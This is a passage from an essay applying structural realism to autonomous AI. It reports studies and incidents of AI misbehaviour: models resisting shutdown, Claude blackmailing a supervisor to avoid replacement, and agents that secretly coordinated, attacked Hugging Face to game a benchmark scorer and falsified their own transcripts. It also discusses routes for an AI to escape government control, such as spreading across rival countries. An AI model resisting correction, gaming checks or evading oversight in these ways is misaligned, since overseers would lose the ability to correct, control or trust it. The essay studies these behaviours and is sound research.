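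Goldstein's other route is civil war. He imagines AI systems living inside existing states with fewer rights than humans, perhaps as slaves, and rebelling much as an oppressed ethnic group might. They could fight as guerrillas even if they were poorly coordinated. He notes that most wars are now civil wars, that these cause most deaths in war, and that research has found states with weak political institutions especially vulnerable to them. If the AIs won a civil war in a weak state, they might turn it into an AI state, which could later fight wars with other states.

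In structural realism, a civil war falls between hierarchy and anarchy. The government still claims authority over the rebels but cannot enforce it in the areas they control, so both sides must provide their own security. If AI rebels lost, the hierarchy would return. If they won, they would probably acquire land, a human population and the old government's ministries, and would then be much closer to a like unit than an AI that had merely escaped.

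However, the weak states where an AI rebellion could most easily defeat the government may be bad places to run an AI, because large data centres need steady electricity and skilled maintenance, which weak states often struggle to provide. The AIs might direct the rebellion from machines in a richer country, but that country's government could then switch them off.

### Chips, electricity and repair

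This difficulty applies well beyond civil wars. Hendrycks calls computing power indispensable for developing and using AI, and describes it as physical, excludable and quantifiable. A chip has a physical location, its holder can keep others from using it, and an inspector can count it. The same is broadly true of generators and spare parts. A government may still be able to find the building an AI runs in, even if it cannot find or persuade the AI itself.

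States depend on others too, so dependence alone does not place an AI in a hierarchy. A country without oil has to buy it abroad, and the seller can demand a high price or refuse to sell. But the seller cannot send officials into the buyer's country to shut off the power. The government of the country where an AI's data centre stands can shut off the centre's power, stop shipments of parts and arrest the technicians. If it can reach the machines, the host government has something closer to command over the AI than the bargaining power foreign suppliers have over a state.

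Some shortages would affect the AI sooner than others. Without electricity, its processors would stop as soon as its batteries and fuel ran out. Without repairs, it would lose machines gradually as disks and cooling pumps failed. A ban on new chips might take years to hurt it, especially if it had a stockpile. An AI preparing to live outside the hierarchy would therefore need its own electricity first, then robots or loyal people to make repairs. It could leave the enormous job of manufacturing chips until last. Until then, it could smuggle chips in or buy them from a government willing to sell, as states under embargo do with weapons.

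An AI could make its machines harder for governments to use against it by spreading itself across several countries that distrust each other. Each government could close only the data centres on its own soil, and it might leave even those open for fear that the AI would move its business to a rival. No authority could make the governments act together, so the anarchy among states would protect the AI from each of them.

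A government could also come to depend on the AI. If the country's hospitals and banks relied on it, the government might have the legal right and the physical means to switch it off, yet never dare to. The government would still constrain the AI in some respects, but would no longer have much command over it.

A friendly state might protect the AI. The AI would then not be in self-help, and it would be autonomous only if the state could not make it obey by threatening to withdraw that protection. If the AI could not run without the government, but the government could run the country without the AI, the AI would in effect be one of the state's weapons. If neither could do without the other, their relationship would be more like an alliance.

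The dependence is therefore a matter of degree, but at present it is very large. A reasonable working test is that the AI remains within a hierarchy if some government could shut down most of it with losses that government would accept, even if it has not yet decided to do so.

### What AI systems did in 2025 and 2026

An AI that could not move to machines beyond its owner's reach would have little chance of leaving the hierarchy. Researchers have therefore tested whether models can copy themselves and keep the copies running. The UK government's AI Security Institute built *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks that cover obtaining resources, stealing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), copying the model onto other machines, and staying there for long periods. The five models in the original study succeeded at many components, but the researchers did not consider them a credible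 threat. Among other things, the models struggled to pass the identity checks required to open financial accounts. Those checks are a small example of hierarchy, since they let a state control an AI through a bank the AI may never have dealt with.

Performance then improved quickly. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a selection of these evaluations, while two models exceeded 60% by the summer of 2025. The strongest models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves onto the machines and keeping their access. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. *SOCK* (2025), a separate benchmark, tested eight models in a controlled setting and recorded successes in 26 of 40 model-task pairings.

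These results are better evidence of what models cannot do than of what they can. As AISI explains, its benchmark tests the components of replication separately, often with simulated banks and cloud companies. A model that fails the components probably cannot replicate by itself, but one that passes them all might still fail if it had to do them in sequence without being noticed.

The figures also predate much stronger models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* describes how GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke through the simulated network of a fictional company. The later model needed just over five hours and no human help to complete a test that AISI had spent five months preparing. The network had no human defenders, but AISI regarded the result as a minimum estimate of the models' abilities. Models this capable would probably do better on at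 least some of the replication tasks. Even a perfect score would show only that a model could leave its owner's machines. It would still have to keep itself supplied while governments looked for it.

An incident in July 2026 came closer to organized action against human wishes. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of AI agents on a benchmark in which they try to break into test software and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

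The agents were surprisingly well organized. One of them coordinated large projects and sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work traceable to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others. This resembles Goldstein's early steps, in which AIs pool their efforts for a common benefit. But *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, as reposted on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent that refused to join the attack because it considered the attack malicious.

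The agents' goal looks much less like a state's ambition. An unintended flaw in the benchmark gave many of them impossible tasks, and they wanted the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR inferred that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. They broke rules on a large scale to get a passing mark, so they were defying an authority whose judgment they still cared about.

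METR's evidence for this motive has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also relied partly on the written reasoning of the agents under investigation, which were trying to falsify their own records. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsified passages. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost except where noted.

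Whatever their motives, the agents remained within a hierarchy, even though they escaped supervision for several days. They ran on machines that OpenAI supplied, and their activity on the message board wound down after many of their runs ended. They had no secure source of electricity or computing power, and METR reported nothing to suggest that they had become a lasting power that OpenAI could not shut down.

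The incident overturns an older reason for leaving AI out of international relations. In *Review*, Arsenault (2023) discusses a book by Bhaso Ndzendze and Tshilidzi Marwala on AI and theories of international relations. She agreed that AI could not then act independently of its programmed instructions, but criticized the book for omitting the question of whether nonhuman agents might eventually challenge the realist focus on states. Hundreds of agents have since planned and carried out an attack that their operator did not want. But an agent that acts independently is not necessarily under anarchy, because it can still have an authority above it, just as a soldier who disobeys orders still has a commanding officer.

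Agents have disobeyed in other cases too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. At AISI, agents also took sustained action against real people during a cyber evaluation. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) recounts that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened the agents' internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its testing. Despite the trouble the agents had caused, AISI still decided whether they would run again and under what conditions.

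## The survival motive in states and in an AI

Waltz bases structural realism on the wish to survive as well as on anarchy. Whether AISI's agents minded being stopped is therefore relevant to the theory, and is a separate question from whether AISI could stop them. An autonomous AI that did not want to survive could exist under anarchy and still have no reason to do most of what the theory predicts.

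### Survival as a means to other goals

In *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz concedes that assuming states want to survive radically simplifies their motives. Beyond survival, he allows that they may want anything from ruling the world to being left alone. He singles out survival because a state needs it to achieve almost any other goal. A state that hopes to spread its religion, lower infant mortality or win back a lost province must first survive. The exception he allows is a state that aims at its own disappearance. East Germany came close to this in 1990, when its voters elected a government committed to joining West Germany, and the state ceased to exist that October.

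Waltz treats survival as a means to other goals, so his argument does not require rulers to feel any special attachment to their states. In his essay on the origins of war, he likewise rejects the assumption that an innate lust for power is enough to cause war. A machine that never evolved to fear death can still work out that it will get more done if it keeps running. The objection that it could not care about survival without that fear would be a good reply to Morgenthau, but it does not refute Waltz's argument.

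For states, Mearsheimer explains, survival means guarding their sovereignty. When Germany annexed Austria in 1938, most Austrians stayed alive, but the Austrian state did not survive because it no longer made its own decisions. The nearest equivalent for an AI would be to keep pursuing its own goals through its own decisions. An AI that lost a data centre could survive in this sense through a copy elsewhere. If someone rewrote its goals, it would not have survived, even if every machine kept running.

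### Balancing with only two requirements

Waltz also sets only two requirements for balance-of-power politics, anarchy and the wish to survive. Ruggie explains how these conditions lead to balancing. When self-help leads one unit to strengthen itself, perhaps by building a larger army, the others must copy it or risk failing, and by copying it they limit its gains.

In Waltz's theory, a balance of power requires only anarchy and units that wish to survive. Under a higher authority, a threatened unit could turn to that authority for help, and a unit with no wish to survive would have no reason to respond to a rival's new army. Waltz thinks two great powers balance just as readily as a larger number, mainly by building up their own strength. The conventional view was that a balance needs more than two, preferably five, so that one can join the weaker side, but he considers this a generalization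 from history. One great power and one AI would therefore be enough for a balance of power.

Ruggie adds that the theory predicts that units will try to balance, not that their forces will end up equal, and he thinks Waltz is careless about this limit. The outcome also depends on how much the units know, how hard it is for them to reach agreements, and many features of the units themselves. An AI could affect any of these. For example, if states could not tell how strong it was, they might do far too little or far too much to balance against it.

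Waltz's second requirement, that units wish to survive, becomes ambiguous when only some of them do. Suppose every state wishes to survive and the AI does not. States would still arm against a strong AI because they would fear what it could do to them, whether or not it wished to survive. But the AI would not arm in response or look for allies, as states usually do, unless its other goals gave it a reason to.

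### Instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, from 2012, made an argument about AI that closely resembles Waltz's argument about states. They concluded that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, a thesis called instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026) lays out the part about survival in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. For a wide range of final goals and situations, an agent would be more likely to achieve its goal if it preserved itself. Agents with those goals are therefore likely to try to preserve themselves, and so to avoid shutdown.

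An AI that wants to prove theorems cannot prove any more once someone has switched it off, just as a state that a neighbour has annexed cannot win back a lost province. Both arguments derive a wish to survive from almost no information about the agent's ultimate goals, and both allow for a few goals that survival would not serve.

The arguments differ over where the danger comes from. In Waltz's theory, the wish to survive leads to self-help only under anarchy. A citizen who wants to survive can rely on the police and does not need an army. Instrumental convergence does not require anarchy. It also applies to an AI at the bottom of a hierarchy, whose own superiors threaten it because they can switch it off. If the instrumental convergence argument is right, it might explain why an AI would try to leave the hierarchy. Waltz's theory would apply once the AI had left.

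Exceptions also affect the two claims differently. Waltz describes a system of many states over several centuries, so a few that cared little for survival would barely change the overall pattern, especially as he expects such states not to last. If there is only one autonomous AI, a claim about most possible goals establishes, at best, a high probability that this AI wants to survive, and it could still be an exception.

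Thorstad's main objection is that an agent may have several final goals, and survival can serve one while harming another. An AI that wants both to prove theorems and to respect people's wishes has a reason to keep running and, when people ask it to stop, a reason to stop. Predicting what it will do requires knowing how much weight each goal has. Thorstad also notes that a catastrophe for humanity would set back many goals an AI might have, so an AI with such goals would have reason to accept shutdown if continuing to run would cause such a catastrophe. He lists Gallow (2025) and several other philosophers who resist the argument.

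States also have conflicting goals, and Waltz deals with this by assuming that survival usually comes first. Thorstad is right that nobody has justified the same assumption for AI in general. His example is less of a problem for an autonomous AI, which by definition obeys no one. But such an AI might still care what people want without taking orders from them, much as a government may care about the welfare of foreigners.

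### What survival is worth to an agent

How much an agent should give up to survive depends heavily on how long its goal lasts. Suppose an AI gains 1 unit of whatever it values in each period it survives, and has a 10% risk of ending in each period. It can cut that risk to 5% permanently by giving up 0.5 units once, at the start.

If the AI's goal covers a single period, protection raises its expected output from 0.90 to 0.95. It would be paying 0.5 to gain 0.05. If the goal has no end date, expected output is the sum of the AI's chances of getting through each successive period:

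without protection: 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9

with protection: 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … = 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19

The same expenditure now yields 10 units. Protection becomes worthwhile quite early, once a goal lasts five periods. It would add about 0.61 to the output of such a goal, but only about 0.43 to that of a goal lasting four, which is too little to justify it.

An agent can have a good reason to survive and still find a particular means of survival too expensive. Guards and generators have to be paid for every year, so a recurring cost may be more realistic. If the AI had to pay 0.5 at the start of every period it was still running, it would pay twenty times on average, for a total of 10 units, which is the whole gain. These sums would be the same if the agent were a state.

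Now suppose that whenever the AI ends, a successor with exactly the same goal is sure to take over at once. The work gets done in every period, so the output over ten periods is 10 with or without protection, and an AI that gave up 0.5 for protection has wasted it. The AI no longer has any reason to protect itself, although its goal has not changed.

A successor removes an AI's reason to protect itself only if the successor is certain, at least when the goal has no end date. If each AI in the line had only a nine-in-ten chance of handing over to another, the line would still die out eventually. Its expected output would be 99 units if no AI protected itself and 109 if the first one did. The gain is still 10, because the first AI would last ten periods longer on average and everything that happened to the line afterwards would be delayed by as much. But for a short goal, a probable successor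 removes most of the gain. An AI with a very long-term goal would thus have reason to keep protecting itself if it had any doubt about who would replace it.

States seldom have successors of this sort. If Germany took over France and ran it well by French standards, most French voters would still lack something they want, which is for France to govern itself. An AI's goal may or may not require that the AI itself pursue it. An AI that wanted theorems proved could welcome being replaced by a better mathematician, unless it wanted to prove them itself. Waltz never had to draw this distinction because he could assume that states would want to keep their independence.

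### What the theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to turn the informal argument into mathematics, starting with Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. Turner's group studied Markov decision processes, in which an agent chooses actions that move it from one situation to another and receives a reward in each. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, summarize the result as showing that optimal behaviour preserves "option value", meaning it keeps possibilities open.

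In a simplified case, an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final situation, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four is equally likely to carry the highest reward, staying on is best three times out of four. This calculation counts possible rewards and assumes that the agent chooses perfectly. It does not show which rewards developers would actually train an AI to pursue.

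Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) took training into account. As Thorstad explains, they consider an agent that has learned a set of rewards under which it behaves perfectly in every situation it met during training. Many sets would fit, since training does not determine the rewards of situations the agent never visited, and Krakovna and Kramár assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any of them. The agent then meets a new situation, in which it can either shut down or move to a place to which it can always return.

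When a set of rewards favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a place the agent can reach by staying on will make the agent prefer to stay on, if it cares enough about the future. So every set of rewards that favours shutdown has a counterpart that favours staying on and fits the training equally well. If there were nine such places, each set would have nine counterparts, and shutdown would be best in no more than about one case in ten.

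The condition about the future matters. If the AI in the earlier example valued each period's unit half as much as the one before, protection would be worth only about 0.17 to it, so it would keep its 0.5 rather than give it up for protection.

Thorstad criticizes the assumption that all the fitting rewards are equally likely. He imagines a person who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time, but knows enough about theft to leave it alone. On Krakovna and Kramár's assumption, learning not to steal garden snakes would not make an AI less likely to steal an albino one. Current models generalize much better than that, though imperfectly, so a model that honours familiar shutdown requests will probably honour many unfamiliar ones. But generalization can also work against shutdown, because a model that has learned to finish its tasks despite obstacles may do so in new situations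 too.

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem that does not depend on counting rewards. It concerns an agent that can prevent someone from pressing a shutdown button, leave the button alone, or press it itself. Under six assumptions, the agent will reliably prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to follow from staying on, and will press the button if it prefers what it expects to follow from shutdown. Most of the assumptions are familiar from decision theory, such as that the agent's preferences are consistent. Thorstad concentrates on the assumption that the agent cares only about the results, and not in itself about whether it has interfered with the button.

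He replies with the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it on request. The dog would prefer to eat the thing, but it also prefers obeying a request to ignoring one. An AI might likewise prefer to obey a request to stop. It might also treat the request as information, because people who urgently ask it to stop have probably noticed something wrong. In either case, knowing what the AI would prefer if nobody had asked it to stop is not enough to predict what it will do when somebody asks.

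Thorstad's reply works for an AI that values people's wishes or trusts their judgment, but an autonomous AI might do neither. If a hostile government demanded that such an AI shut down, the AI would learn little except that the government felt threatened by it, and Thornley's conclusion would apply almost unchanged. States treat demands for surrender in much the same way.

One proposed solution to the shutdown problem also provides some evidence that an agent can be competent without wanting to survive. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid. An agent could lengthen the game by pressing a button, but the researchers designed the rewards to teach it not to prefer long games to short ones. According to Thorstad, the agents learned to collect close to the maximum number of coins for each game length, and they chose short and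 long games almost equally often.

Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities. In one example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An agent of this kind would still choose the short game about half the time, however many coins it could collect in the long one. It would also have no reason to buy the protection that raised expected output from 9 to 19. These are toy agents, and nobody knows whether the method would work on a powerful AI, but they suggest that an agent can pursue a goal very well in the time it has without trying to get more time.

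### States that risk survival for what they covet

Randall Schweller, himself a realist, argued in the 1990s that Waltz's theory suits states that are satisfied with what they have. Other states want what they lack more than they value what they have, and some of these will risk their own destruction to get it. Nazi Germany is the standard example. Schweller also argued that if all states wanted only security, none would have much reason to fear the others, so realists must assume that some states are aggressors to explain that fear. Mearsheimer's argument from uncertainty implies that states would fear each other even without aggressors.

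Waltz allowed that a state may value something more highly than survival, and his theory can accommodate a few small states that do. Schweller's examples are more damaging to the theory because they include some of the strongest states of their day.

An AI that values survival only as a means will give up survival whenever something else serves its goal better. The AI in the earlier example has bought protection and expects to produce 19 more units. If it maximizes expected output, it will accept a gamble that offers an even chance of winning 40 units at once but destroys it whether it wins or loses, because the gamble is worth 20 units on average. A state's rulers would usually have other things to consider, including their own lives, but Schweller argues that some rulers accept gambles of this sort.

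Whether an AI would resemble Waltz's states or Schweller's therefore depends largely on its goal. An AI that wanted to prove as many theorems as possible, with no time limit, would guard its existence carefully, because almost any gamble would risk an enormous number of future proofs. The AI that planned to give up its island after a ten-year experiment would become more careless towards the end. With four years left, protection would no longer be worthwhile on the terms of the example. An AI that wanted one particular thing, such as the destruction of a rival, might sacrifice everything for it, including itself. It would be more extreme than Nazi Germany, which had to survive to enjoy the land it coveted.

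Outsiders might find it hard to judge how reckless an AI is. An AI with working copies in several countries could risk losing a whole data centre in an attack without risking its survival, and a government watching the attack might think it fanatical when it was being quite cautious.

### Whether current models resist shutdown

Most current AI systems work on tasks that end within hours or days. If they want to survive only to complete their tasks, that motive should end when the task does. Researchers have begun to test whether models resist shutdown, but they find it much harder to establish why.

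Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research carried out what Thorstad considers the most comprehensive study so far. They gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and, partway through, warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to keep answering problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. When models were asked to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of trials when its instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else.

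Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) at Google DeepMind ran a similar test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* to find out what caused the behaviour. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro learned about the shutdown | Complied at once |
| --- | --- |
| A notice arrived during the task, without earlier instructions about shutdown | 7% |
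| Earlier instructions told it to comply with any such notice | 84% |
| The instructions also made clear that complying mattered more than the task | 100% |
| They added that a newer model would replace it and its own copy would be wiped | 100% |
| The request to shut down came only after it had finished the task | 100% |

The first figure overstates Gemini's resistance. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including harmless attempts to hand in the answers early, whereas Palisade counted only successful resistance. Under the clarified instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 trials.

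Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models resisted because they had two conflicting instructions and did not know which took priority. Gemini's written reasoning supports this. In a third of the cases where it failed to comply with the original notice, it wondered whether the notice was part of the challenge. It failed less often after it was instructed to comply, but it wondered the same thing in 89% of those failures. In the discussion below the post, one of the investigators compares the test to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the next key will end the game early. Many players would assume that the announcement was part of the puzzle.

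The investigators do not claim that clearer instructions would always work. Some resistance remained after Palisade tried to clarify its instructions, and when the DeepMind team tried Palisade's wordings in its own test, they worked less well than DeepMind's. The results are consistent with a mild preference for survival, but the test is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

Some readers of the post thought the investigators had missed the point. They argued that a model that resists shutdown to finish its maths is doing what instrumental convergence predicts, and does not need a separate survival drive. A defender of the study distinguished a narrow form of convergence, in which a model protects the task its user has set, from a general form, in which it would preserve itself whatever the task. The narrow form is much less alarming if users can prevent it by stating their priorities.

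Both sides can explain why all three models complied once they had finished the task. On the instrumental argument, survival was no longer useful, and on the other view, the instructions no longer conflicted, so the experiment cannot decide between them. For structural realism, the more important question is the general one of whether a survival motive lasts after a task is finished. A state still seeks to survive after it wins a war or completes a railway, and Waltz's account of balancing relies on units that keep this motive from one decade to the next.

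#### Replacement by another model

If an AI wants to survive only to achieve its goal, it should have no reason to resist replacement by a successor it fully trusts to pursue the same goal. How models react to being replaced may therefore show whether they have another reason to survive. Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) placed models in a fictional company. In the scenario Thorstad recounts, Claude 4 had access to emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

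A commenter on the DeepMind post quotes a less well-known result from the same research. In one version, the models had no assigned goal, and the emails said the replacement would have exactly the same priorities and perform better. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail, which a simple instrumental argument would not predict. Some models, however, distrusted the description of the replacement, and one remarked that nobody could verify it. An agent with an open-ended goal and such doubts would have reason to resist. Other models asserted that self-preservation was critical, or appealed to ethical rules they had made up. The Anthropic researchers suspected that a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the scenario all played a part.

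Migliarini and colleagues used a test that does not depend on what models say about themselves. They asked each model whether a company should replace its current software with a slightly better system. The model played the current system in one run and the proposed replacement in the other, with the same performance figures in both. The researchers counted it as self-preservation when a model recommended keeping the current system in the first role and replacing it in the second. Of the 23 models they tested on 1,000 scenarios, 13 did this more than 40% of the time. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4.

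The models often justified keeping their jobs by inventing costs of switching, which they dismissed when they were seeking the job. When the researchers asked models to judge as outsiders, their choices mostly matched those made in the replacement's role, so the inconsistency came mainly from models resisting replacement in the current system's role. When the researchers described the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one, the rate fell from 76.6% to 67.9% for one Qwen model and from 33.2% to 16.7% for a version of it that reasons at length. These drops are broadly consistent with models objecting less to a successor that resembles them.

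However, a model took the side of whichever system it was playing, even one that was not yet running, so its choices do not show that it wanted to preserve itself. Migliarini and colleagues accept that they measured choices and not motives. A low rate also need not mean sound judgment. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 real benchmark results and its own name, it agreed to be replaced by nearly any competitor, including some with lower scores, and an autonomous AI with that habit would not last long as a unit.

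#### Where a survival motive might come from

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems released up to mid-2025, and three of the reviewers independently rated each study's quality. They judged it "weakly plausible" that models tend to preserve themselves, meaning that the evidence points that way but has serious weaknesses. They chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results, and they found none whose results they could confidently apply to real deployments. They doubt that researchers could ever responsibly run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous behaviour, because it would give a model a real chance to escape their control.

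Even clear evidence that a model preferred to keep running would leave its reasons uncertain. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a study of a very small model, notes that a preference for staying on in its benchmark does not demonstrate a motive or an intention. It also mentions work by Potter and colleagues on models that acted to preserve another model. Such behaviour might reflect a shared goal or something the models learned from human writing about loyalty, but it is hard to explain as a wish for their own survival.

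Developers can also train this preference into a model directly. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on short answers that treated the model's continued operation as worth preserving, for instance because a shutdown would lose unfinished work and knowledge of the user. The models were then tested in 36 longer conversations about shutdown, replacement and similar events, and another model scored the transcripts from 1 to 10. One conversation scored 8 because the model argued clearly for its own preservation, although it neither refused nor deceived anyone. A preference trained in this way need not serve any other goal, so it could persist after the model had finished every task, and a trustworthy successor might do nothing to weaken it.

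An AI could acquire a desire to survive, or an unusual willingness to be replaced, during training and keep it after nobody commanded the AI any longer. Waltz could assume that states want to survive without explaining where that motive came from. In an AI, the motive's origin would affect how long the motive lasted and what the AI would give up to survive.

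## Competition, and whether it makes unlike units converge

Waltz's theory does not require every unit to care about survival when it enters the system, because he thinks competition will either change or eliminate those that don't. In *Theory of International Politics*, he writes that if some states do relatively well, "others will emulate them or fall by the wayside". Either way, the surviving units come to resemble the successful ones. An AI that began very unlike a state might therefore become much more like one.

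### Imitation and elimination

Waltz borrows from economics the idea that competition makes units more alike. Suppose a town has five bakeries, and one buys an oven that bakes bread at two-thirds of the usual cost. It cuts its prices, and the others lose customers. Two of them buy the same oven. The other two refuse and go bankrupt, which leaves the town with three bakeries that all use the same kind of oven. Nobody planned this, and the first baker may have chosen the oven only because it fitted her kitchen. Waltz therefore does not need to assume that states are rational, although Mearsheimer thinks the theory is weaker without that assumption.

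Waltz's own example is the Prussian general staff, the permanent body of officers that planned Prussia's wars. After Prussia quickly defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the main continental powers and Japan copied it. Britain and the United States did not, according to Waltz, because they were outside the immediate arena of competition.

Imitation makes units more alike by changing the ones that survive, as when a bakery buys the same new oven as a rival and stays in business. Elimination works by removing units, so when a bakery closes, the average bakery in town changes even though the remaining ones stay the same. Imitation can therefore work on a single unit, if it has a rival worth copying and a reason to fear falling behind. Elimination needs a population with enough failures for a pattern to appear among the survivors.

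Competition of this sort requires several rivals, real losses for those that fail, and practices that others can copy. States meet these conditions less fully than bakeries do. Waltz noted that few states die while many firms do, and asked which would still exist in a hundred years: the United States, the Soviet Union, France, Egypt, Thailand and Uganda, or Ford, IBM, Shell, Unilever and the tractor maker Massey-Ferguson. He bet on the states. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 and Massey Ferguson is now another company's brand, so each list has lost one name so far.

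### How often states die, and why

States have died more often than Waltz's bet suggests. In *State Death* (2007), the first book-length systematic study of the subject, the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted 66 of 207 states that had died by 2000, most of them violently, as Linda Kinstler (2026) reports in *איך מדינות מתות* ("How States Die"). Kinstler gives 207 as the number of states in 1816, but it is probably the number that existed at any time from 1816 on, because Fazal's publisher says that half the countries on an 1816 map have disappeared, but 66 is only about a third of 207.

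The total also depends on what counts as a state. *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816-2011* finds 363 states in its period, partly because older lists left out entire regional systems. By its count, there were 134 states in 1816. The number fell steeply in the mid-nineteenth century as states conquered one another, unified or joined larger ones. It reached its lowest point in 1912 and has grown since 1945.

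Whether so many deaths made the surviving states alike depends on why the others died. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, argues that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are especially vulnerable. If two hostile empires destroy a well-governed country with a modern army because it lies between them, while a badly governed country survives on a remote peninsula, competition has eliminated a state for its location rather than its practices. The survivors may then have little in common except safer locations.

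State death has also been rare since 1945, which Fazal links partly to changing norms about conquest. With less to fear, some states have dropped practices that Waltz would expect them to keep. Costa Rica, for example, abolished its army in 1948 and is still independent. Elimination therefore explains little about why today's states resemble one another.

An AI would probably not benefit from the norm against conquest, because that norm protects recognized states. A government that bombed the AI's data centres within its own borders would not be conquering anybody. The AI could therefore face harsher competition than Costa Rica does. Fazal's work on buffer states also suggests that if the AI had spread its machines across two rival countries for safety, and each government feared that the other was about to capture the AI, both would have a reason to strike first.

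### How South American armies came to look German

Imitation has better historical support. João Resende-Santos, in *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (2007), studied how Chile, Argentina and Brazil copied European armies. After beating Peru and Bolivia in a war that ended in 1883, Chile expected them to seek revenge, and it was also disputing a long border with Argentina. In 1885, it hired a Prussian officer, Emil Körner, to train its officers. It then reorganized its army on German lines and introduced conscription in 1900. Argentina, alarmed by this, brought in German instructors and adopted conscription in 1901. Brazil, which faced less danger, passed a conscription law in 1908 but did not draw its first recruits by lot until 1916.

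The order is roughly what Waltz would predict. The most threatened country copied first, its nearest rival followed, and both chose the army that had won the last great European war. Fear of losing was enough to make the three states' armies alike, since none of the states was eliminated and Chile and Argentina never fought each other.

Peru fits the theory less well. It had lost the war with Chile and had good reason to copy the best army available, yet in 1896 it hired French officers, although Prussia had beaten France. Chile also copied German features that had little to do with winning battles, such as the spiked helmet. Some of this imitation was probably due to prestige, or to learning from contact with foreign officers, which Waltz would put under socialization.

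But all these countries were already states. Chile could copy German conscription because it had a government, a register of citizens and plenty of young men. Resende-Santos shows that like units can become more alike in their methods, but the theory needs stronger support for the claim that competition can turn one kind of unit into another.

### Why sovereign states outlasted city-leagues

Hendrik Spruyt provides some of that support in *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994). He begins with the growth of trade in late medieval Europe, which helped produce several new forms of political organization. France became a sovereign territorial state, trading towns in northern Germany formed the Hanseatic League, and Italy had independent city-states such as Venice and Florence. By the end of the seventeenth century, the League had effectively disappeared and the territorial state had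 become the norm.

Spruyt argues that sovereign rulers were better at organizing their own economies. A king could gradually impose common coins, weights and measures, while the League struggled to make its towns contribute to shared expenses or obey shared rules. War alone does not explain the outcome, since the League was strong enough to defeat the king of Denmark and dictate peace terms in 1370.

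Sovereign rulers also preferred to deal with one another. A treaty with the king of France bound France, but nobody could be sure which towns a treaty with the League would bind. English negotiators asked for a list of its members and could not get a definite one. States had good reason to avoid dealing with the League, and towns had good reason to leave it for the protection of a prince. Its last general assembly met in 1669. City-states lasted longer because other states could deal with them more as they would with a sovereign state, since their governments could speak for a definite territory. Venice remained independent until 1797.

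Spruyt's account supports Waltz's prediction of convergence but weakens his explanation for it. The League lost members and partners as well as battles, and other units' preference for dealing with their own kind helped decide which form survived. The same preference might put an AI at a disadvantage. If its copies all share its goals, it should have no trouble making them obey, so it would avoid the League's internal weakness. But if a government could not tell which machines belonged to the AI, it would have the same problem as the English negotiators who asked the League for a list of its towns.

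### Why companies, empires and states coexisted in the Indian Ocean

In *International Order in Diversity* (2015), Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman describe a system that developed differently. For some three centuries after 1500, very different kinds of power coexisted around the Indian Ocean. The Mughal Empire ruled most of India. The Portuguese crown had a chain of forts and ports. From the early seventeenth century, the English and Dutch East India Companies operated there too, with shareholders in Europe and charters that allowed them to make treaties, raise armies and wage war.

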